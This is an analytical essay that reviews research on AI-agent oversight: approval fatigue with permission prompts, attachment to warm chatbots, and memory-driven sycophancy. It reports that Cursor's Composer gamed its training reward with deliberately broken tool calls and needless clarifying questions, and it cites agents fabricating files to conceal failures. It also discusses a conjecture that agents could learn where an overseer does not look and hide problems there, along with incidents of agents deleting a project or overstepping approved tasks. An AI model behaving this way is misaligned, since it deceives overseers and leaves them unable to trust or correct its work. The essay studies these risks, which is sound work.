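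The drop from 17% to 5% fits habituation, but it could have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Growing trust after so many harmless prompts could also explain part of the drop.

The early figure is more surprising, because about 83% of the testers missed the danger before much repetition or tiredness could build up in the session. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" at work. Others may not have worried about a command in a test environment that held none of their own files. An operator guarding her own bank account would probably do better. Anthropic published the result to support making automated approval the default, and did not report how often testers refused harmless commands.

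By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses these prompts altogether.

### Less scrutiny, or scrutiny of another kind?

An overseer who stops approving each step may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping).

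The first trend could mean that scrutiny is eroding and people are giving up a check they once made. Anthropic prefers to read it as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs redirecting. Approving every step wastes attention if most steps are trivial, and someone who follows the work as a whole may notice a wrong direction that no single command reveals.

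Users' reasons for interrupting give this reading only limited support. In Anthropic's breakdown of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude produced, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. The other common reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Most of these interruptions look like steering, and a user can steer an agent well without noticing a security problem such as a leaked password.

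The rise is also modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and they still let 91% of turns run without interruption. Part of the increase could be mechanical, because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while someone on automatic approval has to interrupt it. The share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40%. For that alone to raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others, assuming those rates stayed constant and all sessions had equally many turns. A gap that large seems unlikely, so the mechanical effect probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but it may explain some of it.

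Experienced users differ from new ones in other ways too. Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to give the agent freedom from the start.

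To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know which of the agent's actions were dangerous and what share of those each group stopped in time. If experienced users have only changed their method, those on automatic approval should stop about as large a share as newcomers who approve each step, but a smaller share if their scrutiny has eroded. Following the same people from their first session would keep other differences between heavy and light users from skewing the comparison. Researchers could also use Anthropic's existing logs to check whether interruptions cluster around risky actions and whether they come before or after the damage.

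The timing matters because intervening after an action works only if someone can undo it. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of calls to outside tools by agents its customers had built were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, one or two of the operator's 200 daily requests would be for irreversible actions. Her share is probably higher because her agent asks only about the actions she chose to control.

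### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Being careful in general seems to protect people from careless approvals less than one might expect. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

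Because the questions covered seven types of action, "at least one" is an easy condition to meet. For single types, the share of developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. Still, an approval prompt interrupts other work and concerns an action that hasn't happened yet, whereas a reviewer can examine finished code at any time. Developers who inspected diffs (lists of the lines changed) were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, perhaps because a diff gave them something concrete to check.

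Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, and some unmeasured habit of heavy users may explain both. But warning overseers about incidents may not be enough to make them read approval requests closely.

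The survey also supports part of Anthropic's reading, since 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. When asked why they step in, 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction and 34% chose a risky or destructive command, reasons that resemble those in Anthropic's breakdown. Wu and colleagues offer as a hypothesis for later research that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Their survey couldn't have tested this because it was taken at one moment.

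After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Yet seven in ten said they paid close attention to permissions. The low detection rate among Anthropic's testers suggests that people may be poor judges of their own attention, although the testers were different people in an artificial setting.

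The practitioners interviewed gave several reasons for approving requests with little scrutiny. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept resembling each other. "So after that, I stopped caring", the practitioner said. Another had three hours to deliver something and read nothing. A third often approved without much thought because of the rush to finish. Some relaxed because the agent had performed well several times, and 31.8% of the survey respondents said the same, so trust plays a part. But Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust or a stable preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or the pressure to deliver.

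### When nobody reads the request

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both). In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agcould remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

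Weak review was often only one of several causes. The model's mistakes contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and failures in the software around it contributed to those in 218. The collection also can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because people post about disasters and seldom about the thousands of requests that went well. But a prompt that nobody reads can lead to permanent loss. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

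Asking for approval every time doesn't guarantee that people will stop an agent from overstepping its task either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. In most cases where the agent overstepped, a participant had explicitly approved the action.

### Rubber-stamping without a bond

People can rubber-stamp an agent's requests without being attached to it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, even though they met the agent in a paid study and had no months of shared history with it. People also learned to ignore the security warnings, which had no name or personality. The booking-software operator might therefore spend only a few seconds on each request and approve nearly all of them even if she would replace the agent without regret.

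Attachment could still have an additional effect. None of these studies measured how people felt about the agent, and some experienced users of Claude Code may have grown fond of it. But the effect may be hard to detect when approval requests are frequent. If an overseer already catches only 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 prompts, attachment can lower her detection rate by five percentage points at most. It could have a larger effect on decisions that she still takes time over, such as whether to reject a plan.

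## How people become attached to an AI system over weeks of use

Attachment can erode an overseer's scrutiny only if working with an agent makes her attached to it. Researchers can test this without an approval queue. They give people an AI system for several weeks, vary how it behaves, and ask them how they feel about it and about losing it.

### An exercise coach called Laura

Bickmore and Picard's *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* reports one of the first trials of this kind, from about two decades ago. The trial tested Laura, an animated exercise coach that talked with inactive people every day for a month and encouraged them to walk more. Of the 101 participants, some used a version of Laura designed to build a relationship with them, while others got equivalent coaching from a version without those social skills. Guo, He and Quan (2026) note in *Before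 Bringing It Up*, a study of AI companions, that the relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted the coach and how willing they were to continue.

Both versions of Laura did the same job, so people trusted the friendlier one more because of its manner. This makes it harder to separate attachment from trust. An overseer's trust in an agent may likewise depend on how the agent talks as well as on what she has learned from its track record.

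### Five settings of warmth

Laura worked from scripts, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trials of a modern language model with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered further questions a month later.

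Within each trial, the researchers randomized how strongly a participant's model sought a relationship, whether the two discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the model had access to their earlier chats.

To set the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour, the researchers altered the model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of the same length, called a steering vector, on pairs of replies in which one reply was warm and personal and the other was impersonal. They then replaced the activations *h* at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, with

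*h* + λ*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. The five versions used λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At zero the model behaved as usual. With a positive λ it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, gradually disclosed more about "itself" and showed interest in the user. With a negative λ it became cold and formal.

Telling a model to be warm would have been simpler than steering it, but participants could have undone the instruction. When the researchers simulated users who asked a model to drop its friendly style, models given only written instructions lost 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points. In a separate check, 297 people confirmed that the steered model's relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ and that its replies stayed coherent.

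The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. On a sycophancy test, the model's score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Some participants may have become attached to a model partly because it agreed with them.

### Wanting more while liking less

The researchers measured attachment mainly by separation distress, asking participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. They also asked whether participants felt understood by the AI, how comfortable they were telling it personal things, and how much they relied on it. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice or information.

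The table gives differences in points on scales from 0 to 100. "Warm" combines the two positive settings of λ and "cold" the two negative ones.

| Measure | Warm minus cold model | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (may be chance) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |
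| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

The six-point difference in separation distress is modest, but people who became sadder about losing the warm model were probably not just missing a more useful tool. Participants rated the warm and cold models almost equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points.

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. The coefficients that Kirk and colleagues report imply a rise of about 2.4 points a week with the warm models and 1.5 with the cold ones, so most of the growth came with repeated use, regardless of the model's warmth.

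But the rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The other measures don't show a steadily deepening bond either. Feelings of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with the warm models. By the end of the first week, people had settled on whether they saw the AI as a friend or a tool. Attachment may form quickly, change little for a while, and become noticeable again when people expect to lose the system. If so, an operator need not be much more attached to an agent in her sixth month with it than in her second, and if she checked it less by then, the decline would need another explanation.

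In the first conversation, participants found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. They had tired of the warm models a little and grown to like the cold ones. Yet after a month with a warm model, they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, which was not true after a single conversation.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking something and wanting it, which psychologists also study in gambling and drug use. They sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 44.8% came to both like and want the AI more, while 23.4% came to want it more but like it less. They call the second pattern a signal of dependency, and estimate that using a warm model instead of a cold one produced it in one additional person out of every 20.

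It is easy to read too much into the 23.4% figure, because people were sorted only by whether their trends went up or down. A tiny change counted the same as a large one, and the jump in distress in the final week would have tipped many people towards "wanting more". The average effects are better evidence that liking and wanting can diverge. They also suggest that an overseer could stop finding her agent charming and still be attached to it.

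### Why the warmest model wasn't the most attaching

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at the maximum, as were the model's appeal and people's wish for more AI companionship. Raters had found that relationship-seeking kept rising up to the maximum, so people probably reacted against too much of it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A model that claims to have had a childhood or gushes over people may remind them that it is a machine.

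This matters for work agents because few of them are effusive. The researchers also scored 100 models that companies released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to the neutral setting. An ordinarily friendly agent may therefore be close to the level of relationship-seeking that makes people most attached.

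### Who said goodbye

People may report feelings they think researchers want to hear about, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took longer but earned participants no extra pay.

After four weeks of use, 44% of people chose to say goodbye to the AI, compared with 28% of those who had talked with it only once. Those who said goodbye reported more separation distress, averaging 65.6 points, compared with 35.9 for those who left without saying goodbye.

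The 28% is a useful baseline because a single short conversation probably wouldn't create much of a bond. Most of those goodbyes were probably due to politeness or curiosity, which could account for a similar share after four weeks. The remaining difference of 16 percentage points may be due to repeated use, but this is uncertain because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the longer or shorter trial.

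Warmth had a less clear effect on goodbyes than on reported feelings. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm model, but many also said goodbye to the coldest, and overall the rates didn't differ reliably between warm and cold models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people said goodbye to the coldest model to see how a stiff, formal system would respond. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other warmth settings.

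### What access to past chats changed

When the model had access to their earlier conversations, 83.6% of participants thought it was personalised to them, compared with 33.0% when it did not.

Memory had little effect on the bond. People whose model had memory rated it 3.0 points higher as a friend and their impression that AI is conscious 4.5 points higher. Warmth shifted the same two ratings by 14.5 and 11.0 points. Memory made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, or to their emotional and social health. Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some aspects of the relationship over time but had no detectable effect on most measures.

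The researchers suggest that a warm manner may create an illusion of memory. Participants rated the warm models 8.9 points more personalised than the cold ones, even when the model had no access to past chats. The trial was also a limited test of memory, since the model could recall at most a few hours of conversation. By contrast, the booking-software operator's agent has records of six months of joint work, and she would have to rebuild some of that knowledge if she lost it.

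### How often attachment shows in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people behave when they choose to use an AI, rather than when researchers pay them to use one in a trial. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using a language model to rate each relevant conversation for signs of attachment. Mild attachment meant a comfortable bond with pleasant routines. Moderate attachment meant a strong bond that replaced other relationships, as when a user wrote that the AI understood them better than anyone. Severe attachment meant that users had tied their sense of who they were to the AI.

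According to Anthropic, which led the research, about 1% of conversations showed attachment. It was mild in about one conversation in 150, moderate in one in 450 to 500, and severe in one in 1,200. In the moderate and severe cases, users most often gave the AI the role of substitute therapist or romantic partner.

The share of users who are attached could be much higher or lower than the 1% rate across conversations. If a tenth of users were attached but showed it in only a tenth of their conversations, the rate would be 1%. A few strongly attached users who had very many conversations could produce the same rate. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell these cases apart or see whether anyone's attachment grew.

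Measured rates of attachment also depend heavily on the product. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. In 63.2% of them, the user showed at least one behaviour that the researchers link to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring important judgements to the AI. These behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of the users' messages, and the researchers found signs of harm in 10.5% of the conversations. People who choose a companion app and then donate their chats are unlikely to resemble the average office worker.

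Sharma and colleagues' data contain one hint of a link between attachment and weaker judgement. They identified conversations in which the AI might have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a suspicion without evidence. In these conversations, users who showed stronger signs of attachment more often appeared to have adopted the false belief or acted against their own values. This is only a correlation, and a personal crisis could make someone both cling to an AI and act rashly. Most of the cases also concerned relationships and other personal matters.

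The study provides little evidence about work agents because its first step removed purely technical conversations. Anthropic reports a near-zero rate of potential distortion for software development, but that rate partly reflects the filtering and doesn't measure attachment. The data might not show whether a developer had grown fond of a coding agent.

### From a chatbot to a work agent

The operator of the booking-software business uses her agent far more than participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had to use the model. The trial required twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, or 100 to 200 minutes in total. She spends 100 minutes a day on approvals, so she reaches that total within two days. People who used AI heavily before the trial reported about 11 points more separation distress than those who had rarely or never used it. Heavy use might have made them more prone to attachment,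 or people who take to AI easily may use it more.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, reports another four-week trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. Participants largely decided for themselves how much to use it, so this finding doesn't show whether use caused dependence or the reverse.

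An overseer's conversations with her agent are also about invoices and code rather than her feelings. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, conversations that were less personal produced weaker bonds on most measures. People who discussed politics relied on the AI less, felt less understood, told it less and were less interested in AI companionship afterwards. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. But the difference in separation distress, the measure closest to attachment as an overseer might feel it, was only 1.9 points, which could be chance. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, talking about non-personal topics was associated with greater dependence among heavy users. Practical subject matter may therefore limit an overseer's bond with her agent without preventing it.

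People also sometimes mix practical and personal use. One person interviewed by Guo and colleagues had used the same AI bookkeeping app for several years, both to log expenses and as a kind of diary. A debate about British policy also doesn't represent joint work well. The operator and her agent have dealt with a server failure together, and she may feel grateful for the help, whereas no participant in these trials depended on the chatbot to keep a business running.

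That dependence makes it harder to tell whether she is attached to the agent or only finds it useful. Nguyen and colleagues cite a questionnaire that could help, because it scores task-oriented and emotional dependency separately.

Unlike a participant in a chatbot trial, the operator also has to answer for what her agent does, and a mistake could lose her a customer or $50,000. That gives her a reason to keep her distance, and a costly error might end any attachment she has formed. But accountability doesn't always outweigh gratitude. Rhonda, for example, kept using her chatbot after it failed her before an investor meeting.

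Four weeks is also short compared with the life of a persistent agent. One longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. But it examined companionship and loneliness, so it can't settle whether a bond with a work agent keeps growing after the first month.

The trials measured feelings and intended use, but not error detection. In the simple model, attachment lowers an overseer's error detection by *a* × *b* points a month, where *a* is the growth of attachment and *b* is its effect on checking. The trials help estimate *a* but not *b*. The reliance measure doesn't help estimate *b* either, because it counts acting on the AI's advice whether the advice is good or bad.

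Kirk and colleagues also collected data that come closer. Each week, participants talked with the AI about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, in tasks designed to test how well it could persuade them. The results, which the researchers plan to publish separately, could show whether a model persuades people more easily when they are attached to it, though someone it persuades to donate might still notice an unfamiliar account number on an invoice.

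## What memory does to the relationship between agent and overseer

The operator of the booking-software business works with an agent that has six months of notes about her customers, habits and past decisions. The notes save her from explaining everything again each morning. They may also change how she feels about the agent and how it answers her.

### From a conversation to a note and back

A language model keeps nothing from a conversation once the session ends, so separate software has to save what might matter later. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this software extracts facts and preferences from past conversations, stores them, retrieves the ones that seem related to a new request, and inserts them into the text the model reads. If an operator asks for a reminder to a customer who pays late, the software might retrieve a note that the operator dislikes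 a harsh tone. The model then writes a gentle letter, and the operator may never see the note.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT may save a memory after any turn of a conversation, while Claude does so at the end of a session. Many assistants put the whole list of memories in front of every new conversation instead of searching it. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial memory system Mem0, when tested on chats about moral questions, returned an average of only 1.3 notes per chat, or about 35 words.

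Work agents save procedures as well as facts. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied two such agents in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. OpenClaw keeps its memory as text files in the agent's workspace, and Hermes-Agent runs a background process that rewrites its notes about the user. Someone who runs OpenClaw on her own machine can edit these files directly. Asking the agent to change them is less reliable. In a test with the model MiniMax-M3, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after simulated users had asked twice for a correction or deletion.

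### Feeling remembered

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students talked with a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The agent retrieved fragments of earlier conversations and opened each session by referring to the last one. After every session, the students used seven-point scales to rate their enjoyment, sense of familiarity and comfort with personal topics, as well as the quality of the conversation and how well the agent remembered them.

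The students' ratings of the agent's memory depended partly on how the relationship was already going. Each additional point of enjoyment in one session predicted a memory rating 0.34 points higher in the next, controlling for the earlier memory rating and lasting differences between students. Familiarity had a similar effect. Comfort with personal topics also predicted later memory ratings, but a second analysis did not confirm that result. Average memory ratings stayed flat over the ten sessions, even though the agent had more to draw on each day.

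A memory rating one point higher also predicted a rise of 0.17 points in comfort with personal topics at the next session. Such comfort is one ingredient of closeness but not a direct measure of it. Everyone used the same memory system, so the study can't show that a better one would bring people closer. One of the two questions behind the memory rating also asked whether the agent understood the student, so a pleasant conversation alone could raise the rating. An overseer's sense of being known is therefore weak evidence that the agent's notes are accurate.

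Forgetting can undo the effect. After the agent forgot the name of one student's cat, the student stopped trying to build a relationship and used the sessions as speaking practice.

In *GROW*, Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) gave 30 undergraduates an AI coach for a week to help them set and pursue goals. They concluded that trust depended more on the coach remembering earlier goals and following up on them than on warm wording in individual messages. Students who lost trust called the coach robotic, shallow or inattentive, but didn't complain that it failed to care.

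The researchers inferred this conclusion from survey answers. They had no control group and didn't vary warmth and memory separately, and a student who calls a reply "robotic" may be objecting to its tone. Kirk and colleagues varied the two separately and found that warmth affected the bond far more than memory did. The studies may not conflict, since the first was about trust and the second mainly about attachment. Perhaps continuity persuades people that an agent is reliable while warmth makes them fond of it, but neither study tested that.

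Continuity can lead overseers to trust an agent more than they should. An agent that remembers the hosting company's old account number may still be unable to recognise a fraudulent new one.

People may also start to explain less. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) followed 19 people for 14 days as they used an AI companion with memory. The participants' messages became shorter while their ratings of the companion's helpfulness rose. They may have relied on it to fill in the background, or they may have tired of typing. If the operator's instructions get shorter too, more of each task will depend on notes that she hasn't reread.

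She has also put work into those notes. Ten minutes of corrections a day over 130 working days is nearly 22 hours. A new agent would need much of that teaching again, so she has a practical reason to value this one even if she feels no bond with it. She might also check its work less when it applies a rule she taught it, because the rule seems like her own. But the agent may have saved a different rule from the one she meant.

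### How memory makes models more agreeable

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who made 90 requests each on average. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an internet forum, whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's past chats, and with a short memory profile distilled from those chats.

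| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past chats (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Long context can also raise sycophancy regardless of what it contains. In three models, unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised it by 5 to 15 points.

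Bensal and colleagues found another reason why notes can do more harm than the chats they come from. They simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception, ran them through one of three memory systems, and then asked the model a related question. They counted how often it switched from an answer it had got right without context to a wrong one that matched the user's belief. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole chat, and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from the memory systems. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% with the chat to at most 3.7% with notes.

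The worst system, Mem0, tended to save the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, Mem0's agreement rate on moral questions fell from about 42% to 7%. Replacing its notes with equally short summaries of both sides of the conversation cut the rate from 41% to about 13%. Memory therefore doesn't have to make a model this agreeable, since much depends on what the software saves.

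Suppose the operator's agent once objected to a supplier's duplicate invoices and she replied that they were normal. If the note in the agent's memory records only her reply, the agent may not object to duplicates next month, and she loses a warning that might have led her to check them.

Mao and colleagues tested agents that choose what to write down. A simulated user made a doubtful claim in one session, and the agent then answered related questions in a new session with only its notes carried over. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs if the agent had saved it and in 35.6% if it hadn't. The agents might have saved the more persuasive claims, which would exaggerate the difference, but a gap of 28.4 points remained when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

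In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims phrased as procedures but only 7% of those phrased as opinions. Much of what an operator tells a work agent is procedure, so mistaken instructions are especially likely to last.

Other experiments had similar results. When Xiang and colleagues placed a user's mistaken memory before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. Pulipaka and colleagues report a median sycophancy failure rate of 97% across 18 models, but they searched for cases that made models fail, so we can infer little from it about everyday use.

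None of these experiments included an approval queue. They show that memory can make a model defer to what a user believes or wants to hear, which is different from exploiting gaps in an overseer's checking.

### Could an agent learn what its overseer doesn't inspect?

Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect, then choose plans, explanations or timing that hide a problem from her. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources, but an agent can do this without knowing a particular person's habits.

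The conjecture holds only if the agent's memory contains traces of how the operator reviews its work, the model infers from them what she doesn't check, and that inference changes how it works. For example, a note that she wants one-line summaries for mail settings but full details for invoices would record an ordinary preference and also show where she checks least.

A study by Jain and colleagues gives some support to the inference step. They asked two models to guess students' political views from their chats. The students rated 71% of GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses and 45% of Claude Sonnet 4's as at least somewhat accurate. When a model understood a student's views better, its explanations of policy also moved closer to those views. But reflecting someone's politics is very different from putting poor work where an overseer won't find it.

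Researchers could test the conjecture directly by giving two copies of an agent the same tasks and memories that differ only in what the overseer checks. In one memory, she questions invoices and ignores mail settings, and in the other she does the reverse. If each copy's errors shifted towards the work its overseer ignored, the conjecture would have its first solid support. An agent might produce this pattern without trying to deceive, just by putting more effort into the work she tends to question.

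### When approvals count as success

Memory adapts an agent to one overseer, while training can adapt a model to everyone who uses it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which weaker review makes approval easier to get, training that rewards those approvals favours work that is easy to approve, and such work weakens review further.

If overseers caught fewer flawed requests, the model would have less incentive to avoid errors. Suppose training gives one point for an approved request and none for a refused one, and overseers approve every sound request. If they catch a share *d* of flawed requests, a flawed request earns 1 − *d* points on average, so the model earns *d* more points by avoiding an error. When the detection rate falls from 80% to 16%, that reward falls from 0.8 to 0.16 points. The model could also earn more without fixing anything, by wording its summaries so that overseers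 catch fewer flawed requests.

The evidence for the loop varies by link. Anthropic's coding study supports the first link, since testers refused a dangerous command far less often after 50 or more prompts.

There is also good evidence that companies train on users' decisions. The coding tool Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Accepting an edit is a smaller decision than authorising a payment, but it counts in training as a sign of success in much the same way.

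Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they improved version 1.5 using A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users. The share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit's survival is probably a better signal than a click on "approve", because users have more time to notice a problem.

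Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the rate of edits was falling. These cases show that a model can learn to exploit flaws in how a company scores feedback, but they don't show a model taking advantage of tired reviewers.

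Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to get something done are stricter than a benchmark. That is true of failures users notice, but someone who never notices a wrong refund has no reason to send an angry message or undo it, so the training signal may look the same as for a correct one.

For the last link, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. The studies make it plausible that polished work gets less scrutiny, but they don't follow overseers and models through repeated rounds of training. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They propose checking approval signals against independent measures of review quality before training on them, and tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires.

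The operator's own lapses would hardly affect a model trained on millions of decisions. But even if she reviewed everything properly, she could receive a model shaped by other people's careless approvals.

### A new model under the old name

Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Users reach it through a setting called "Auto", which keeps its name while the model behind it changes. The booking-software operator's agent might also keep its name, manner and notes through several changes of model, and she would have little reason to reconsider how much she trusts it.

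An improved model can make fewer errors and still have more of them reach customers, if the errors occur where the operator isn't used to looking. Suppose the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 requests, all in currency conversions. The operator learned to check those carefully and missed only two. The new version makes ten errors in 1,000 requests, but they are all wrong recipients on customer letters, which she barely reads. If she catches two, the other eight reach her customers, four times as many as before, even though the agent's error rate has halved.

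Mao and colleagues' results show a shift of this kind. In four families of models, the newest generation relied on users' doubtful claims much less often than its predecessors. But saving a claim raised the newest models' failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%, a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.6 for the older models. An overseer who had learned to watch for agreement during the conversation would now do well to spend more time checking the notes.

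Updates to the software around the model can matter too. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 20.7% in OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 did much worse in OpenClaw than in Hermes-Agent. A track record therefore applies to a particular combination of model, software and memory.

Keeping an agent's notes through an update doesn't ensure that the new version will use them the same way. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, memory profiles from the same students made Gemini 2.5 Pro far more sycophantic but left GPT 5.1 about as sycophantic as before. The operator's updated agent may still know which customers pay late and how she likes her release notes, but respond differently when she is wrong. For requests that could lose her $50,000, she would be safer treating the new version as an agent with no track record.

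## Whether names, job titles and warmth make reviewers miss more errors

People can grow attached to an AI system within weeks, and their checking can weaken without any attachment. Researchers have more trouble testing whether attachment itself makes an overseer miss more errors, because they can't assign someone a six-month bond. Most of the relevant experiments instead vary how an AI system is presented, by changing its name, job title or friendliness.

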